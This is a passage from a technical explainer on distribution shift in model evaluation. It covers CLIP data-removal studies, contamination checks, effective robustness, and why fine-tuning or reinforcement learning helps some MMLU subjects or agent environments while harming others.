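The researchers then trained CLIP from scratch on 57 million natural images and on other sets of the same size. They also removed images of the wrong style from the tests. Accuracy on the cleaned tests, in per cent, was:

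| Training data | Natural images | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| 13 million of them replaced with renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| Random web images | 37.0 | 39.6 |

The model trained without renditions lost more than half of its accuracy on renditions and none on natural images. The middle row is the best control because the random web images also include many collages and other ambiguous pictures. The proportional loss was about the same with smaller training sets, down to 4 million images. Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that CLIP's apparent robustness to changes in style came largely from training on those styles, and wrote that this directly challenged the 2023 conclusion.

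The model trained on natural images did transfer to some extent, since 17.8% is far above chance on tests with hundreds of classes. Models that started with more natural images also needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions. However, if 2% of the 57 million images were not natural, that leaves about a million images, some of which may have been drawings.

### Why the two removals disagree

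Pruning the nearest images shows whether a model needs training images very similar to the test item, while removing a style shows whether it needs any images in that style. A model might learn what drawings look like from sketches of cats, learn what dogs look like from photographs, and combine the two to recognise a sketch of a dog. It would then lose little accuracy if only the dog sketches were deleted from its training data, but a lot if all sketches were.

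Redundancy can produce the same pattern. If fifty training images contain roughly the same information and an experimenter deletes the ten closest to the test item, the other forty may be enough. A small drop in score therefore means only that the deleted images added little to those that remained.

The same would apply to MMLU. Suppose researchers delete every reworded copy of its professional law questions from a corpus, and the law score falls by two points. They then delete all legal text, and the score falls by thirty. The score would depend little on copies and heavily on legal text, so either result alone could mislead. Pruning near neighbours mainly removes exact or reworded copies, while removing a style is more like removing a topic or a type of task. A report of a removal experiment should therefore name the grade of exposure it removed.

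### Tests designed to be unfamiliar

Researchers can also change the test instead of the training data. ImageNet-C, an older OOD test, adds noise, blur, fog or compression damage to photographs. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out in *LAION-C* that web images already contain such flaws, so a good score may reflect familiarity with them. They designed six artificial distortions that should be rare even on the web. One rebuilds a photograph as a mosaic of other pictures with similar colours, and another redraws it as bent vertical lines.

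One paper checked that the images in its new test were unfamiliar by comparing image features with the Fréchet inception distance, which is larger when two collections have less similar features. The distance from LAION's images was about 70 for the new test and about 40 for ImageNet-C. The paper also cited the models' lower accuracy on the new test, but this may only mean that the test is harder.

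A fine-tuning experiment separates difficulty from unfamiliarity. One large model classified 99.8% of undistorted images correctly and 45.2% of mosaics. After fine-tuning on images with the same six distortions, it got 80.6% of the mosaics right. The split used earlier for domain shifts gives

$$99.8-45.2=(99.8-80.6)+(80.6-45.2)=19.2+35.4.$$

About 19 points of the loss can be attributed to difficulty and about 35 to unfamiliarity. The split is approximate because the fine-tuned model may have learned cues that only work on these distortions.

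Even so, the best web-trained models matched or beat the best of 19 human participants on most distortions, although people did better on the strongest version of the vertical lines. This is compatible with the result for renditions, because the distorted pictures were made from photographs of ordinary objects such as cats and bottles, so their content was familiar even though their appearance was OOD. An MMLU question in an invented layout would have the same limitation, since it would test whether a model can handle a new format rather than a new subject.

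### Removal experiments with language models

In *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026), models trained on documents chosen by a filter did better than models trained on a random selection. To test whether the filter had simply picked documents containing test questions, the researchers deleted every row of the corpus that shared a 13-word sequence with any of 303,139 items from 12 benchmarks. This removed 0.13% of the 630 million rows. They then applied the filter to the remainder, trained a model with 1.34 billion weights from scratch, and compared it with a model trained on randomly selected rows. Separately, they rescored models without the test items that overlapped with the corpus.

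They concluded that contamination does not explain the filter's advantage. This is convincing for word-for-word copies, because neither model had trained on any. But Spiesberger and colleagues' search of Olmo 3's data suggests that reworded copies would have passed the 13-word check. The experiment also compares two ways of choosing data, so it does not measure how much of any model's MMLU score comes from copies. A model this small may score close to guessing on MMLU, in which case removing copies could lower its score only slightly.

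*MultiSynt/MT* (2026), which presents a training corpus translated into 36 languages, compares training with and without flagged documents to verify that removing them has no measurable effect. The filter flagged only 0.0002% of the documents. Removing so little text could hardly change an average score, even if it changed the answers to the few copied questions.

A more sensitive comparison looks at copied and uncopied questions separately. Let "full" be the model trained on all the data and "cut" the model trained without the copies. The effect of the copies is then

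$$\bigl(A_{\text{full}}-A_{\text{cut}}\bigr)_{\text{copied}}-\bigl(A_{\text{full}}-A_{\text{cut}}\bigr)_{\text{uncopied}}.$$

Suppose the full model gets 92% of the copied medical questions right and the cut model gets 75%, while on uncopied medical questions they score 70% and 69%. The gap is 17 points on the copied questions and 1 point on the uncopied ones, so the copies added about 16 points to the questions they match. Subtracting the second gap removes any general difference between the two models, such as a lucky training run. It would also remove any benefit the copies brought to other medical questions, so researchers should publish both gaps as well as the difference between them.

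Removing a whole subject from the pre-training data is harder than removing a visual style. Drawings have flatter textures than photographs, and people can learn to label images as one or the other. Legal knowledge appears outside legal texts, in news reports, novels and online arguments. A filter strict enough to catch all of it would also delete much of the text about politics and business, so a drop in the model's accuracy in law could have several causes.

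### Accuracy on the line

Outsiders usually cannot retrain a large model, but they can compare many existing ones. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained or collected large sets of image models and tested each on ID and OOD data. When they plotted each model's OOD accuracy against its ID accuracy, the points often fell close to a straight line.

The line appears most clearly after a probit transformation. If Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, the probit of an accuracy A is Φ⁻¹(A). An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2. This stretches the top of the scale, where each further point of accuracy is harder to gain. The pattern is

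$$\Phi^{-1}(A_{\text{OOD}})\approx w\,\Phi^{-1}(A_{\text{ID}})+b,$$

where w is the slope of the line and b its height.

The line explained 99.6% of the variation in transformed OOD accuracy for 219 models trained on ImageNet and tested on ImageNet-V2, a new test set collected in almost the same way. In experiments, training longer, adding data from the same source and changing the model design moved models along the line but rarely off it.

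The linear relation between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on new data doesn't always hold. Among models that look for tumours in tissue images, those with 95% accuracy on familiar hospitals scored from about 50% to 95% on a new one. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, found that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can make the relation negative. A strong linear relation across a whole test can also hide negative relations within parts of it. Researchers therefore have to check that the linear relation holds before using it.

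### Effective robustness

A model that is better on familiar data will usually be better on unfamiliar data too. To find out whether a model has any further advantage, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, introduced effective robustness. They fitted a line to ordinary models and subtracted its prediction from a model's OOD accuracy:

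$$\rho(f)=A_{\text{OOD}}(f)-\beta\bigl(A_{\text{ID}}(f)\bigr).$$

Here β gives the OOD accuracy that the line predicts for a model with f's ID accuracy. A model on the line has ρ = 0. In 2023, Mayilvahanan and colleagues used a line of this kind to get the 14% they expected on sketches.

An intervention can raise effective robustness, ρ, without improving OOD accuracy, because lowering ID accuracy also lowers the predicted OOD accuracy. Taori and colleagues therefore also measured relative robustness, the change in OOD accuracy that the intervention produces. An intervention is useful only if both numbers are positive. Among the 204 ImageNet models they examined, only training on larger and more varied data improved effective robustness on several natural shifts, and it did not always do so.

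However, a model trained on more varied data has a different training distribution, so ImageNet may no longer be the right in-distribution test for it.

### When the models have different training data

In an invented example, model M is trained on medical textbooks and model W on medical web pages. Both take a test drawn from the textbooks, a test drawn from the web pages, and then a new veterinary exam.

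| Test | Model M | Model W |
|---|---|---|
| Questions from textbooks | 80% | 60% |
| Questions from web pages | 60% | 80% |
| Veterinary exam (OOD) | 60% | 60% |

Taori and colleagues used the logit, ln(A/(1 − A)), which has much the same effect as the probit and is easier to calculate. Suppose that models trained on textbooks follow this line:

$$\operatorname{logit}(A_{\text{OOD}})=\operatorname{logit}(A_{\text{textbook}})-0.98.$$

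M's score of 80% has a logit of 1.39, from which the line predicts a logit of 0.41, or 60%, so M's effective robustness is zero. W's score of 60% has a logit of 0.41, from which the line predicts −0.57, or 36%, so W appears to have an effective robustness of 24 points.

If web questions are the ID test and web-trained models follow a line of the same shape, the result reverses. M now appears to have a 24-point advantage, and W has none. Each model looks robust when its ID accuracy is measured on data from the other model's training source, because that score understates its accuracy on data like its own training data.

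Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, found this reversal in real image models. Their repair uses one ID test for each training source and fits a plane instead of a line:

$$\operatorname{logit}(A_{\text{OOD}})=w_1\operatorname{logit}(A_1)+w_2\operatorname{logit}(A_2)+b.$$

To fit it, they trained models on each source alone and on mixtures of the two. In the example, if both weights are 0.5 and b is −0.49, the prediction for M is 0.5 × 1.39 + 0.5 × 0.41 − 0.49 = 0.41, or 60%. The prediction for W is the same, so neither model has any effective robustness.

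In the real data, models trained on LAION images had an average advantage of 6.0 points when ImageNet was the only ID test, and 0.0 points with both ID tests. Adding variables always improves a fit on the models used to make it, but adding the second ID test also reduced the average advantage of downloaded LAION models that were not used in the fit, from 22.6 points to 1.3.

Web data still help with recognising drawings, since the LAION models classify more of them correctly. But the two-test comparison shows that these models' accuracy on unfamiliar images is about what one would predict from their accuracy on both familiar sources. LAION's own test images presumably include some drawings, so the second ID test partly accounts for exposure to that style. The two-test comparison also weakens the comparison with the 14% figure in the 2023 pruning study, because that figure used ImageNet as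 the only ID test.

A single effective robustness figure can also hide variation. *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)* (Tu, Deng and Gedeon, 2024) found that CLIP models were more robust than other models on six of ten visual factors, including texture and colour, but less robust to unusual poses. CLIP models trained on two web collections formed separate lines.

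The repair is hard to apply to MMLU. Shi and colleagues note that it requires full knowledge of every model's training data, which rules out most leading language models. Even with an open corpus, someone would have to build the ID test by turning a sample of web text into questions with known answers. The repair is more practical when the reference data are fine-tuning sets, since these usually include held-out questions of the same kind.

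### Whether the distinction survives broad pre-training

Some of these results suggest abandoning the ID/OOD distinction for models trained on much of the web. Tests that were OOD for ImageNet models are often not OOD for models trained on web data, and outsiders cannot inspect most training corpora to check. Yu and colleagues add that no model can generalise to data that bear no resemblance to its training data, so success on a test implies some overlap.

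MMLU's professional law questions support this view, because a web corpus almost certainly contains statutes, court opinions, textbooks and practice questions for the bar exam. But test data can still be OOD. A question about a statute passed after the training data were collected may depend on a rule that appears nowhere in them. And in the experiment on renditions, leaving one style out of the training data reduced accuracy on that style by more than half. The distinction is still real, even though many existing tests no longer measure it.

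A second view keeps the distinction but ties it to a named stage of training. In 2021, Miller and colleagues used "ID" for the fine-tuning distribution when they fine-tuned pre-trained models, while noting that the pre-training data changed what the term meant. In two of their tasks, models with and without pre-training fell on the same line, so the fine-tuning distribution remained a useful reference. In a third, identifying animals in photographs from automatic cameras, the pre-trained models followed a different line. The researchers suggested that the pre-training data included more camera angles.

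Under this view, professional law counts as OOD in the OpenBookQA protocol, so any drop in the law score caused by fine-tuning is a side effect outside the fine-tuning domain. The view does not explain how the model learned any law.

A third view is that we should measure the degree of exposure instead of applying a yes-or-no label. The two CLIP experiments support this view best, because the answer changed with how much related material the researchers removed. Exposure short of exact copies matters for language models too. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* reports gains from training on text that resembles test questions, even after word-for-word matches with the tests were removed, so a label that recorded only copies would miss this effect.

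Professional law has enough questions for this test. An evaluator could rank all 1,534 by their closest match in an open corpus, divide them into five bands of about 307, and report accuracy in each. With accuracy near 50%, the 95% margin of error would be about 6 points per band, small enough to detect a steep rise in accuracy as the matches get closer. Abstract algebra would have only 20 questions per band and a margin of about 22 points. In either subject, the evaluator would also lack a common unit for comparing different kinds of match, such as a reworded bar question and a textbook chapter on the same rule.

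A paper that evaluates an intervention only needs to name the training stage whose data the test is out-of-distribution (OOD) from, if it limits its claim to the base model used. A claim about what the base model can do beyond its pre-training data also needs the graded record of pre-training exposure, and preferably a removal experiment. For a model fine-tuned on OpenBookQA, the entry for professional law might read "OOD relative to the fine-tuning data; extensive exposure to the topic in pre-training; number of copied questions unknown".

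## Why one intervention can help some subjects and harm others

An intervention produces one changed model that answers the questions in every subject, but its accuracy can rise in law and fall in medicine. This can happen because the subjects differ from the training data in different ways, and because the model had learned some subjects better than others before the intervention. Several mechanisms can make the effect uneven, and more than one can operate at once.

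### Different kinds of shift

A remedy for one kind of distribution shift may not help with another, or may make it worse. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on exam questions in English law and then runs MMLU, whose professional law questions follow American law. Jurisprudence, the philosophy of law, covers much the same ground in both countries, so the test questions in that subject are mostly just new inputs (covariate shift), and practice with legal language may raise the score. In professional law, the same facts sometimes have different legal consequences in the two countries (concept shift), so training on the English rule teaches the model the wrong answer to the American question.

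Subpopulation shift needs a different remedy. If a fine-tuning set is 95% medicine and 5% law, giving the law questions more weight during training would probably improve the law score. It would do little for abstract algebra, which is not in the set, and it might lower the medicine score by a few points.

### Knowledge that the model has in only some subjects

Fine-tuning on a few thousand questions adds few facts and mostly changes how the model uses what it learned in pre-training, for instance by making it work through a problem step by step before answering. Researchers call this elicitation. A model pre-trained on many chemistry textbooks may improve at chemistry after practising step-by-step arithmetic, because it had already learned the chemistry and lacked only the habit of calculating. The same practice cannot teach it about a court ruling that was missing from its pre-training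 data.

Let κ_k be the share of subject k's questions that the model gets wrong even though it has the necessary knowledge. An intervention that only elicits knowledge can raise accuracy in that subject by at most κ_k. If κ is 20% in chemistry and 2% in law, and the intervention corrects half of these errors, accuracy rises by ten percentage points in chemistry and one in law.

### Room for improvement

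A model that already gets 95% of a subject right can gain five points at most, but it can lose far more. Suppose an intervention corrects a share r of the model's wrong answers and spoils a share d of its right ones, with the same two rates in every subject. The change in accuracy is then

$$\Delta_k=r\,(1-A_k)-d\,A_k.$$

With r = 1/3 and d = 1/20, a subject that starts at 50% gains about 14 points, while a subject that starts at 95% loses about 3. The change is zero where A_k = r/(r + d), which is 87% here. The intervention treats every question alike, so the effects differ in sign only because the starting accuracies differ. A method that helped nearly every subject on a weak model could therefore harm many of them on a stronger one.

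Errors in the answer key reduce the room further in subjects such as virology, because extra knowledge cannot earn those points.

### Competition for the same weights

Training on one subject changes weights that other subjects also use. The gradient of a subject's loss, written ∇L, is the direction in which a change to the weights raises that loss fastest. If a small training step of size η lowers the loss on subject j, its effect on subject k is approximately

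$$L_k^{\text{after}}-L_k^{\text{before}}\approx-\eta\,\nabla L_k\cdot\nabla L_j.$$

The step improves subject j. It also improves k if the two gradients point in similar directions, which makes their product positive, but it makes k worse if they point in opposing directions. In law, for example, "consideration" means something given in exchange for a promise. Heavy training on contracts might strengthen that sense of the word enough to interfere with answering an ethics question in which it means careful thought.

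This kind of decline is called forgetting. Adding ethics questions to the training data may prevent it, since each step then has to lower the loss on both subjects.

### Cues that inform in one subject and mislead in another

Multiple-choice questions often contain clues to the answer that have nothing to do with the subject. *From Raw Corpora to Domain Benchmarks* (Sharma, Wolfers and Yıldız, 2025) cites evidence that models can often answer popular multiple-choice tests without seeing the questions. One possible clue is the length of an option, since question writers may add qualifications to the correct answer to make it strictly true.

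Suppose a model always picks the longest option. In subject A, this is right 90% of the time. In subject B, the question writers made wrong options long to mislead test-takers, so it is right only 20% of the time, worse than guessing. An intervention then makes the model work out the answer by a sound method that is right 75% of the time in both subjects.

| | Subject A | Subject B | Average, equal weights | Average, weights 0.8 and 0.2 |
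|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longest option | 90% | 20% | 55% | 76% |
| Sound method | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Change in points | −15 | +55 | +20 | −1 |

The intervention looks excellent when the subjects are weighted equally, but slightly harmful when subject A supplies 80% of the questions. The average change becomes negative once A's share passes about 79%. If the model switched methods on only half of the questions in each subject, every figure in the bottom row would halve but keep its sign.

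For a claim about unfamiliar data, the sound method is probably better than the shortcut, even if the average score falls by a point, because its accuracy does not depend on the question writers' habits. The shortcut's accuracy in a new subject is unpredictable.

### Matching the method to the shift in image recognition

Image recognition researchers met this problem before language models were widely used. They had proposed many training methods meant to make classifiers robust to distribution shift. In 2020, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared such methods in a test suite called DomainBed. Jiang and Teney (2024), in *OOD-Chameleon*, summarise that study and several later ones as showing that no single method beats plain training (minimising the average error on the training data) across a range of datasets.

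Jiang and Teney argue that each method makes its own assumptions about the shift, so a method that suits one dataset fails on another. They built a selector, a small neural network that predicts which of five methods will suit a dataset before anyone trains a model on it. To create examples, they resampled CelebA, a collection of labelled photographs of faces, into 720 tasks with known shifts. In one task, the classifier had to recognise a slightly open mouth, and lipstick was the misleading cue. The selector's inputs included the size of each dataset and the strength of its shifts.

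Each method's score was its error on the worst group, such as people with open mouths and no lipstick. On CelebA tasks that the selector had not seen, using the standard image model ResNet18, plain training had an average worst-group error of 57.8%. The best single method, which discards examples from the larger groups, had 49.8%. Letting the selector choose a method for each task lowered the error to 47.7%, and a perfect choice every time would have given 44.9%. With CLIP as the image model, a different single method was best, by only 0.2 points. Part of the gap between the selector and the perfect choice is probably luck, because the lowest of five noisy results tends to understate the method's true error.

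Some versions of the selector were decision trees, whose rules people can read. These trees favoured discarding examples when the shift was severe and the dataset was not too small. When the shift was mild, they favoured plain training or duplicating rare examples. The selector as built handles only two classes and two values of the misleading attribute, so an evaluator could not apply it to MMLU. A multi-subject test such as MMLU also poses a difficulty that these experiments did not, because one fine-tuned model has to serve all 57 subjects, and the method that suits the shift in law may be wrong for chemistry.

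### Reinforcement learning in six domains

The fullest evidence on language models comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model writes several answers to a problem, a program or another model checks them, and training makes the correct ones more probable. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) applied it to six domains: mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles, questions about tables, and simulation (working out a program's inputs or outputs without running it).

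They took 3,000 problems from each domain and trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from 2024, separately on each set. Another run used all 18,000 problems together. They compared the models on 13 tests, keeping the checkpoint with the best average on those same tests, which biases the scores somewhat upward.

The model improved at mathematics, code and science even when the training problems came from other domains, but it mostly improved at logic, simulation and tables only when trained on problems from the same domain. Cheng and colleagues suggest that pre-training had covered mathematics, code and science heavily, so any practice in reasoning could elicit what the model already knew, whereas it had to learn new skills for the other three.

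The explanation based on pre-training exposure is a hypothesis, because the researchers did not measure how much of each domain the pre-training data contained. Difficulty could also explain the results. Within mathematics and code, data from other domains improved scores on the easier tests much more than on the harder ones. The tests with the lowest starting scores, including a set of abstract grid puzzles and a simulation test, gained almost nothing. Those two tests belong to domains with supposedly little pre-training exposure, so both explanations predict the same result for them. Researchers could measure exposure by repeating the experiment on a model with a public corpus, such as Olmo 3. They would also need some easy logic puzzles to separate the effect of exposure from that of difficulty.

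Practice with the required answer format may also explain part of the pattern. The logic problems required an answer inside special tags, and the simulation problems required a structured block of data. Cheng and colleagues continued each run until accuracy stopped rising, so that the model had time to learn the format. They also repeated the experiment with a 32-billion-parameter version, which follows instructions better from the start, and found much the same pattern. However, the larger model improved modestly on table problems when trained on data from other domains. Cheng and colleagues attribute this partly to better instruction following, so some of the smaller model's trouble with tables may have had little to do with reasoning about them.

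A separate analysis tests the idea of elicitation more directly, using pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. If an untrained model finds the right answer within many attempts, training may only have made that answer more frequent. On AIME24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, the untrained 7-billion-parameter model caught up with the trained one at 64 attempts. On logic-grid puzzles, the trained model solved problems that the untrained one did not. These results fit the hypothesis, but the trained 32-billion-parameter model also stayed ahead of its untrained version on AIME24, and pass@k results vary with the sampling settings.

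Pass@k would not work on MMLU, because a model that guesses at random among four options has a 94% chance of picking the right answer at least once in ten attempts. An evaluator would have to remove the options first.

### Mixed training

The model trained on all six domains did about as well on each domain as the model trained on that domain alone, and sometimes better. Both models were trained on the same 3,000 problems from that domain, so adding 15,000 problems from the other five did no visible harm. This is evidence against strong competition for weights, at least among six domains. Cheng and colleagues warn that interference may appear when developers mix more domains.

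They then trained models of both sizes on all 92,000 of their problems. The table compares their 32-billion-parameter model with Open-Reasoner-Zero, a mathematics-focused model that started from the same base. Scores are in per cent.

| Test | Mathematics-focused model | Six-domain model |
|---|---|---|
| AIME24 (mathematics) | 47.5 | 34.9 |
| SuperGPQA (1,000 of its questions) | 46.1 | 43.6 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming contests) | 22.0 | 29.3 |
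| HiTab (tables) | 63.3 | 82.0 |
| Logic-grid puzzles | 0.5 | 45.2 |

The two models differ in more than their mix of training data, so this is not a controlled comparison. Still, it shows that a test can cover many subjects and miss a difference in skill. SuperGPQA spans many subfields, but an evaluator who used only that test would have found the mathematics-focused model slightly better and missed the gap in logic puzzles. Some of that gap probably reflects the answer format, because the puzzles gave partial credit and filling in the grid at random should have earned more than 0.5%.

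### Harder mathematics problems

In another experiment, Cheng and colleagues kept the training subject the same but varied its difficulty. They trained the 7-billion-parameter model for 200 steps on either the full set of mathematics problems or a filtered set of mostly harder ones. MATH500 and AMC are also mathematics tests, HumanEval has short programming exercises, and MultiHiertt has questions that require reading several tables. The figures are the best accuracies reached within the 200 steps.

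| Test | Domain | All problems (%) | Harder problems (%) | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | Mathematics | 75.8 | 78.6 | +2.8 |
| AMC | Mathematics | 52.1 | 58.4 | +6.3 |
| AIME24 | Mathematics | 15.8 | 21.7 | +5.9 |
| HumanEval | Code | 82.3 | 73.1 | −9.2 |
| LiveCodeBench | Code | 11.1 | 10.7 | −0.4 |
| HiTab | Tables | 56.5 | 53.5 | −3.0 |
| MultiHiertt | Tables | 32.0 | 35.5 | +3.5 |

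The mean change over the seven tests is +0.8 points. Scores on the three tests in mathematics, the training subject, rose by an average of 5.0 points, but an average fall of 2.3 points on the other four offset much of this gain.

Domain alone does not explain the losses. Both clear losses came on the easier test in its domain, while scores on the harder code and table tests changed little or improved. Cheng and colleagues conclude that training on very hard data risks harming performance on easy tasks in other domains. Starting scores probably contribute too, since HumanEval could fall much further from 82% than LiveCodeBench could from 11%.

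The samples are small, with a change of about 15 of 164 exercises on HumanEval and 6 of 200 questions on HiTab, and a second pair of training runs might give different figures. The table probably understates the harm in one respect. During training on the harder problems, accuracy on HumanEval collapsed after about 100 steps and accuracy on HiTab after about 150. The table gives the best result within each run, which comes from before the collapse, so a developer who kept the final model would have lost more accuracy.

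Besides changing the difficulty of the problems, the filter removed those that a strong model never solved and those that a weak model solved more often than the strong one, because both patterns suggest that the dataset's answer is wrong. Some of the gain in mathematics may therefore come from more accurate answers.

### Agents trained in one environment

In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) found a sharper version of the same trade-off in agents, systems in which a language model takes a series of actions to complete a task. They used reinforcement learning to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in one of four simulated environments, then tested it in all four. The environments were ALFWorld (household chores), WebShop (an online shop), Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle) and SciWorld (a laboratory). They ran each experiment three times.

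The table gives the model's success rates before this training, in per cent, and then the changes in percentage points. The last column is the plain average of the four changes.

| Training environment | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 21.9 | 38.3 | 14.1 | 18.0 | – |
| ALFWorld | +60.6 | −7.8 | −4.3 | −8.0 | +10.1 |
| WebShop | −4.9 | +28.7 | −5.1 | −4.2 | +3.6 |
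| Sokoban | −1.9 | −4.3 | +35.7 | −5.0 | +6.1 |
| SciWorld | −2.1 | −2.5 | −2.1 | +20.2 | +3.4 |

Every run improved the environment it trained on and harmed the other three. The average is positive each time because one large gain outweighs three smaller losses. Choosing the run with the best average would mean choosing ALFWorld, which did the most damage elsewhere. (Liu and colleagues give two figures for WebShop after training on ALFWorld. The other one would make that loss 20.5 points and the average change +7.0.)

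Similarity between environments did not predict the losses. ALFWorld and SciWorld both require the agent to find and handle objects in rooms, yet training on ALFWorld lowered the SciWorld score by 8.0 points, while training on Sokoban lowered it by only 5.0. Longer training does not explain the difference either. After twice as many steps, the Sokoban-trained model had gained more in its training environment than the ALFWorld-trained model had in its own, and it still did better overall in the remaining environments.

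Before the reinforcement learning shown in the table, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the model on example episodes from ALFWorld, WebShop and SciWorld, but not Sokoban. They compared it with a version that skipped this warm-up and had only brief practice on WebShop. When both versions trained on Sokoban, WebShop success fell from 34.4% to 15.0% without the warm-up, but only from 38.3% to 34.0% with it. When both trained on WebShop, Sokoban success stayed at about 12.5% without the warm-up, but fell from 14.1% to 9.0% with it.

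The warm-up protected the environments it covered, but it seems to have made the model more likely to forget Sokoban, the only environment it didn't cover. The changes on Sokoban are a few points on a low base, so this second effect needs confirmation. WebShop is out-of-distribution relative to the Sokoban training but not relative to the warm-up, which probably explains much of the protection.

Liu and colleagues also compared agents that wrote out their reasoning before each action with agents that acted immediately. Among warmed-up models trained on SciWorld, success on ALFWorld was 19.8% with written reasoning and 6.2% without. They conclude that reasoning preserves skills outside the training environment. On Sokoban, however, agents did better without written reasoning in three of the five comparisons. After training on WebShop, for example, the warmed-up model solved 9.0% of the puzzles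 with reasoning and 12.5% without.

In a final experiment on misleading cues, Liu and colleagues added irrelevant details, such as the colour of a wall, to half of the training episodes. They wanted the agent to learn to pick out what mattered, to protect its performance on unfamiliar tasks. For the warmed-up model trained on WebShop, this raised success on ALFWorld from 17.0% to 25.8%, with smaller gains on Sokoban and SciWorld. Without the warm-up, it raised success on ALFWorld from 10.8% to 17.8% but lowered it on Sokoban from 12.8% to 11.0%.

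### Instruction tuning and knowledge of a field

Developers usually turn a pre-trained model into an assistant through instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on requests and good replies. Sharma and colleagues examined whether this reduces the model's knowledge of particular fields. They compared the pre-trained and tuned versions of six model families on artificial intelligence, biology, economics and the physics of society.

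Their test uses sentences from research papers. Each sentence stops just before a technical term, and the score is the rank the model gives the missing term among all possible continuations. For example, one sentence about reinforcement learning ends with "the use of an Experience", and the missing word is "Replay". They chose ranks over probabilities because instruction tuning distorts a model's confidence, which would make the two versions hard to compare.

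Instruction tuning generally worsened the ranks, but how much varied widely between model families and between fields. Sharma and colleagues describe this as an "alignment tax" on domain knowledge. The same change could therefore worsen a model's rank slightly in economics and much more in biology.

Some of the loss may come from a change of habit rather than lost knowledge. A tuned model has learned to reply to people, so continuing a sentence from a paper is unfamiliar to it. It might rank "Replay" lower in that setting but still explain experience replay well when asked. Asking both versions of the model plain questions about the same terms would help separate the two causes.

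### Effects that carry over to new subjects

Some interventions work about as well in subjects that their training data barely covered as in other subjects. Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, fine-tuned models to estimate the probability that an answer was correct. They used about 20,000 graded answers from a mixture of 16 datasets and six models of the LLaMA-2 and Mistral generation. The training data contained almost nothing from the social sciences, but on MMLU the estimates were about as good in the social sciences as in the other broad groups of subjects.

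A model could do this in two ways. It could judge whether the answer fits the question, or it could learn which topics tend to produce wrong answers. The second way is a shortcut that should fail in a new subject with a different error rate. To separate the two, Kapoor and colleagues replaced the answers in the training data with incorrect options but kept the original grades. Only the shortcut could then lower the training error. The resulting estimates were surprisingly good but much worse than those of models trained on the real answers, so those models had learned more than which topics were difficult.

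The evidence is limited because the comparison covers broad groups, and an average over a dozen social sciences could hide a failure in econometrics. The pre-training data also covered all of these subjects, so the result applies only to a shift from the fine-tuning data.

Transfer to a new format was less reliable than transfer to a new subject. Kapoor and colleagues also trained a simpler estimator that used the model's internal features without changing them. After training on multiple-choice questions, it did poorly on the same MMLU questions when they were asked without answer options. Fine-tuning the model itself transferred much better. So the training method can matter as much as how different the subjects are.

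Tool use provides a second apparent counterexample. *Can Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning Generalize Across Diverse Domains?* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to write and run short programs while solving mathematics problems, then tested it on other material. The table gives accuracy in per cent for Qwen2.5-7B. GPQA tests advanced science, TheoremQA tests applying theorems, and WebInstruct mixes questions from many fields.

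| Version | GPQA | TheoremQA | WebInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 32.4 | 41.4 | 60.4 |
| Tool, without training | 28.5 | 35.2 | 52.3 |
| Tool, after training on mathematics | 35.6 | 50.3 | 73.6 |

Access to the tool alone lowered all three scores, and training on mathematics raised them above the starting point. Chen and colleagues report a similar trend in each of five fields within WebInstruct, including biology and philosophy. They argue that the model learned how to use a tool, a skill that does not depend on the subject.

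That may be right, but the table has no model trained the same way without the tool, so some of the gain could come from reinforcement learning in general. Most of the questions are also in mathematics and science, where Cheng and colleagues found that training on almost any domain helped. The result would be more surprising in history or law, where a program has little to calculate.

Overconfidence is common to many subjects, so one correction can reduce it in all of them, as Laplace-LoRA did in all four MMLU groups of the OpenBookQA protocol. Answering correctly, however, takes different knowledge in each subject. An evaluator should therefore expect a calibration method to have more uniform effects than a method that aims to raise accuracy, but should still check whether this holds.

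### Telling the mechanisms apart

A list of 57 changes in accuracy does not reveal which mechanism produced them, but a few additional measurements can narrow it down.

To check whether differences in starting accuracy explain the uneven results, an evaluator can record whether each question was answered correctly before and after the intervention. In each subject, r is the share of wrong answers that became right, and d is the share of right answers that became wrong. If r and d are each similar across subjects, differences in starting accuracy explain most of the uneven results. If d is 4% in most subjects but 30% in medical genetics, the intervention has affected medical genetics differently. Running the unchanged model twice gives the values of r and d that chance alone produces, which can be large when the model samples its answers.

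Checking for misleading cues requires changing the questions. Suppose the score on professional law falls by ten points, and the evaluator suspects that the old model was choosing the longest option. The evaluator can pad the wrong options in a sample of questions, which removes the cue without changing the right answer. If the old model's accuracy drops sharply on the padded questions and the new model's does not, the law score fell largely because the new model stopped using the shortcut.

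Forgetting and missing knowledge can both leave a model unable to answer a question, but they call for different remedies. If the original model could answer without seeing the options and the fine-tuned model can't, fine-tuning probably caused the forgetting, and repeating it with some law questions mixed in should prevent much of the loss. If neither model could answer, training on more relevant text is more likely to help. To check a suspected concept shift, someone has to read the questions that only the original model answered correctly and see whether the fine-tuned model's answers would be correct under the rules in the fine-tuning data.

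## Estimating the effect subject by subject

Checks for forgetting or misleading cues are worth running only if the change they would explain is real. A six-point change in medical genetics, a subject of 100 questions, may come from the intervention or from the luck of which questions the test contains. To tell these apart, an evaluator can work in this order:

1. Run the model before and after the intervention on the same questions, with the same prompt and scoring.
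2. Subtract the old score from the new one on each question.
3. Compute the average difference and its standard error for each subject.
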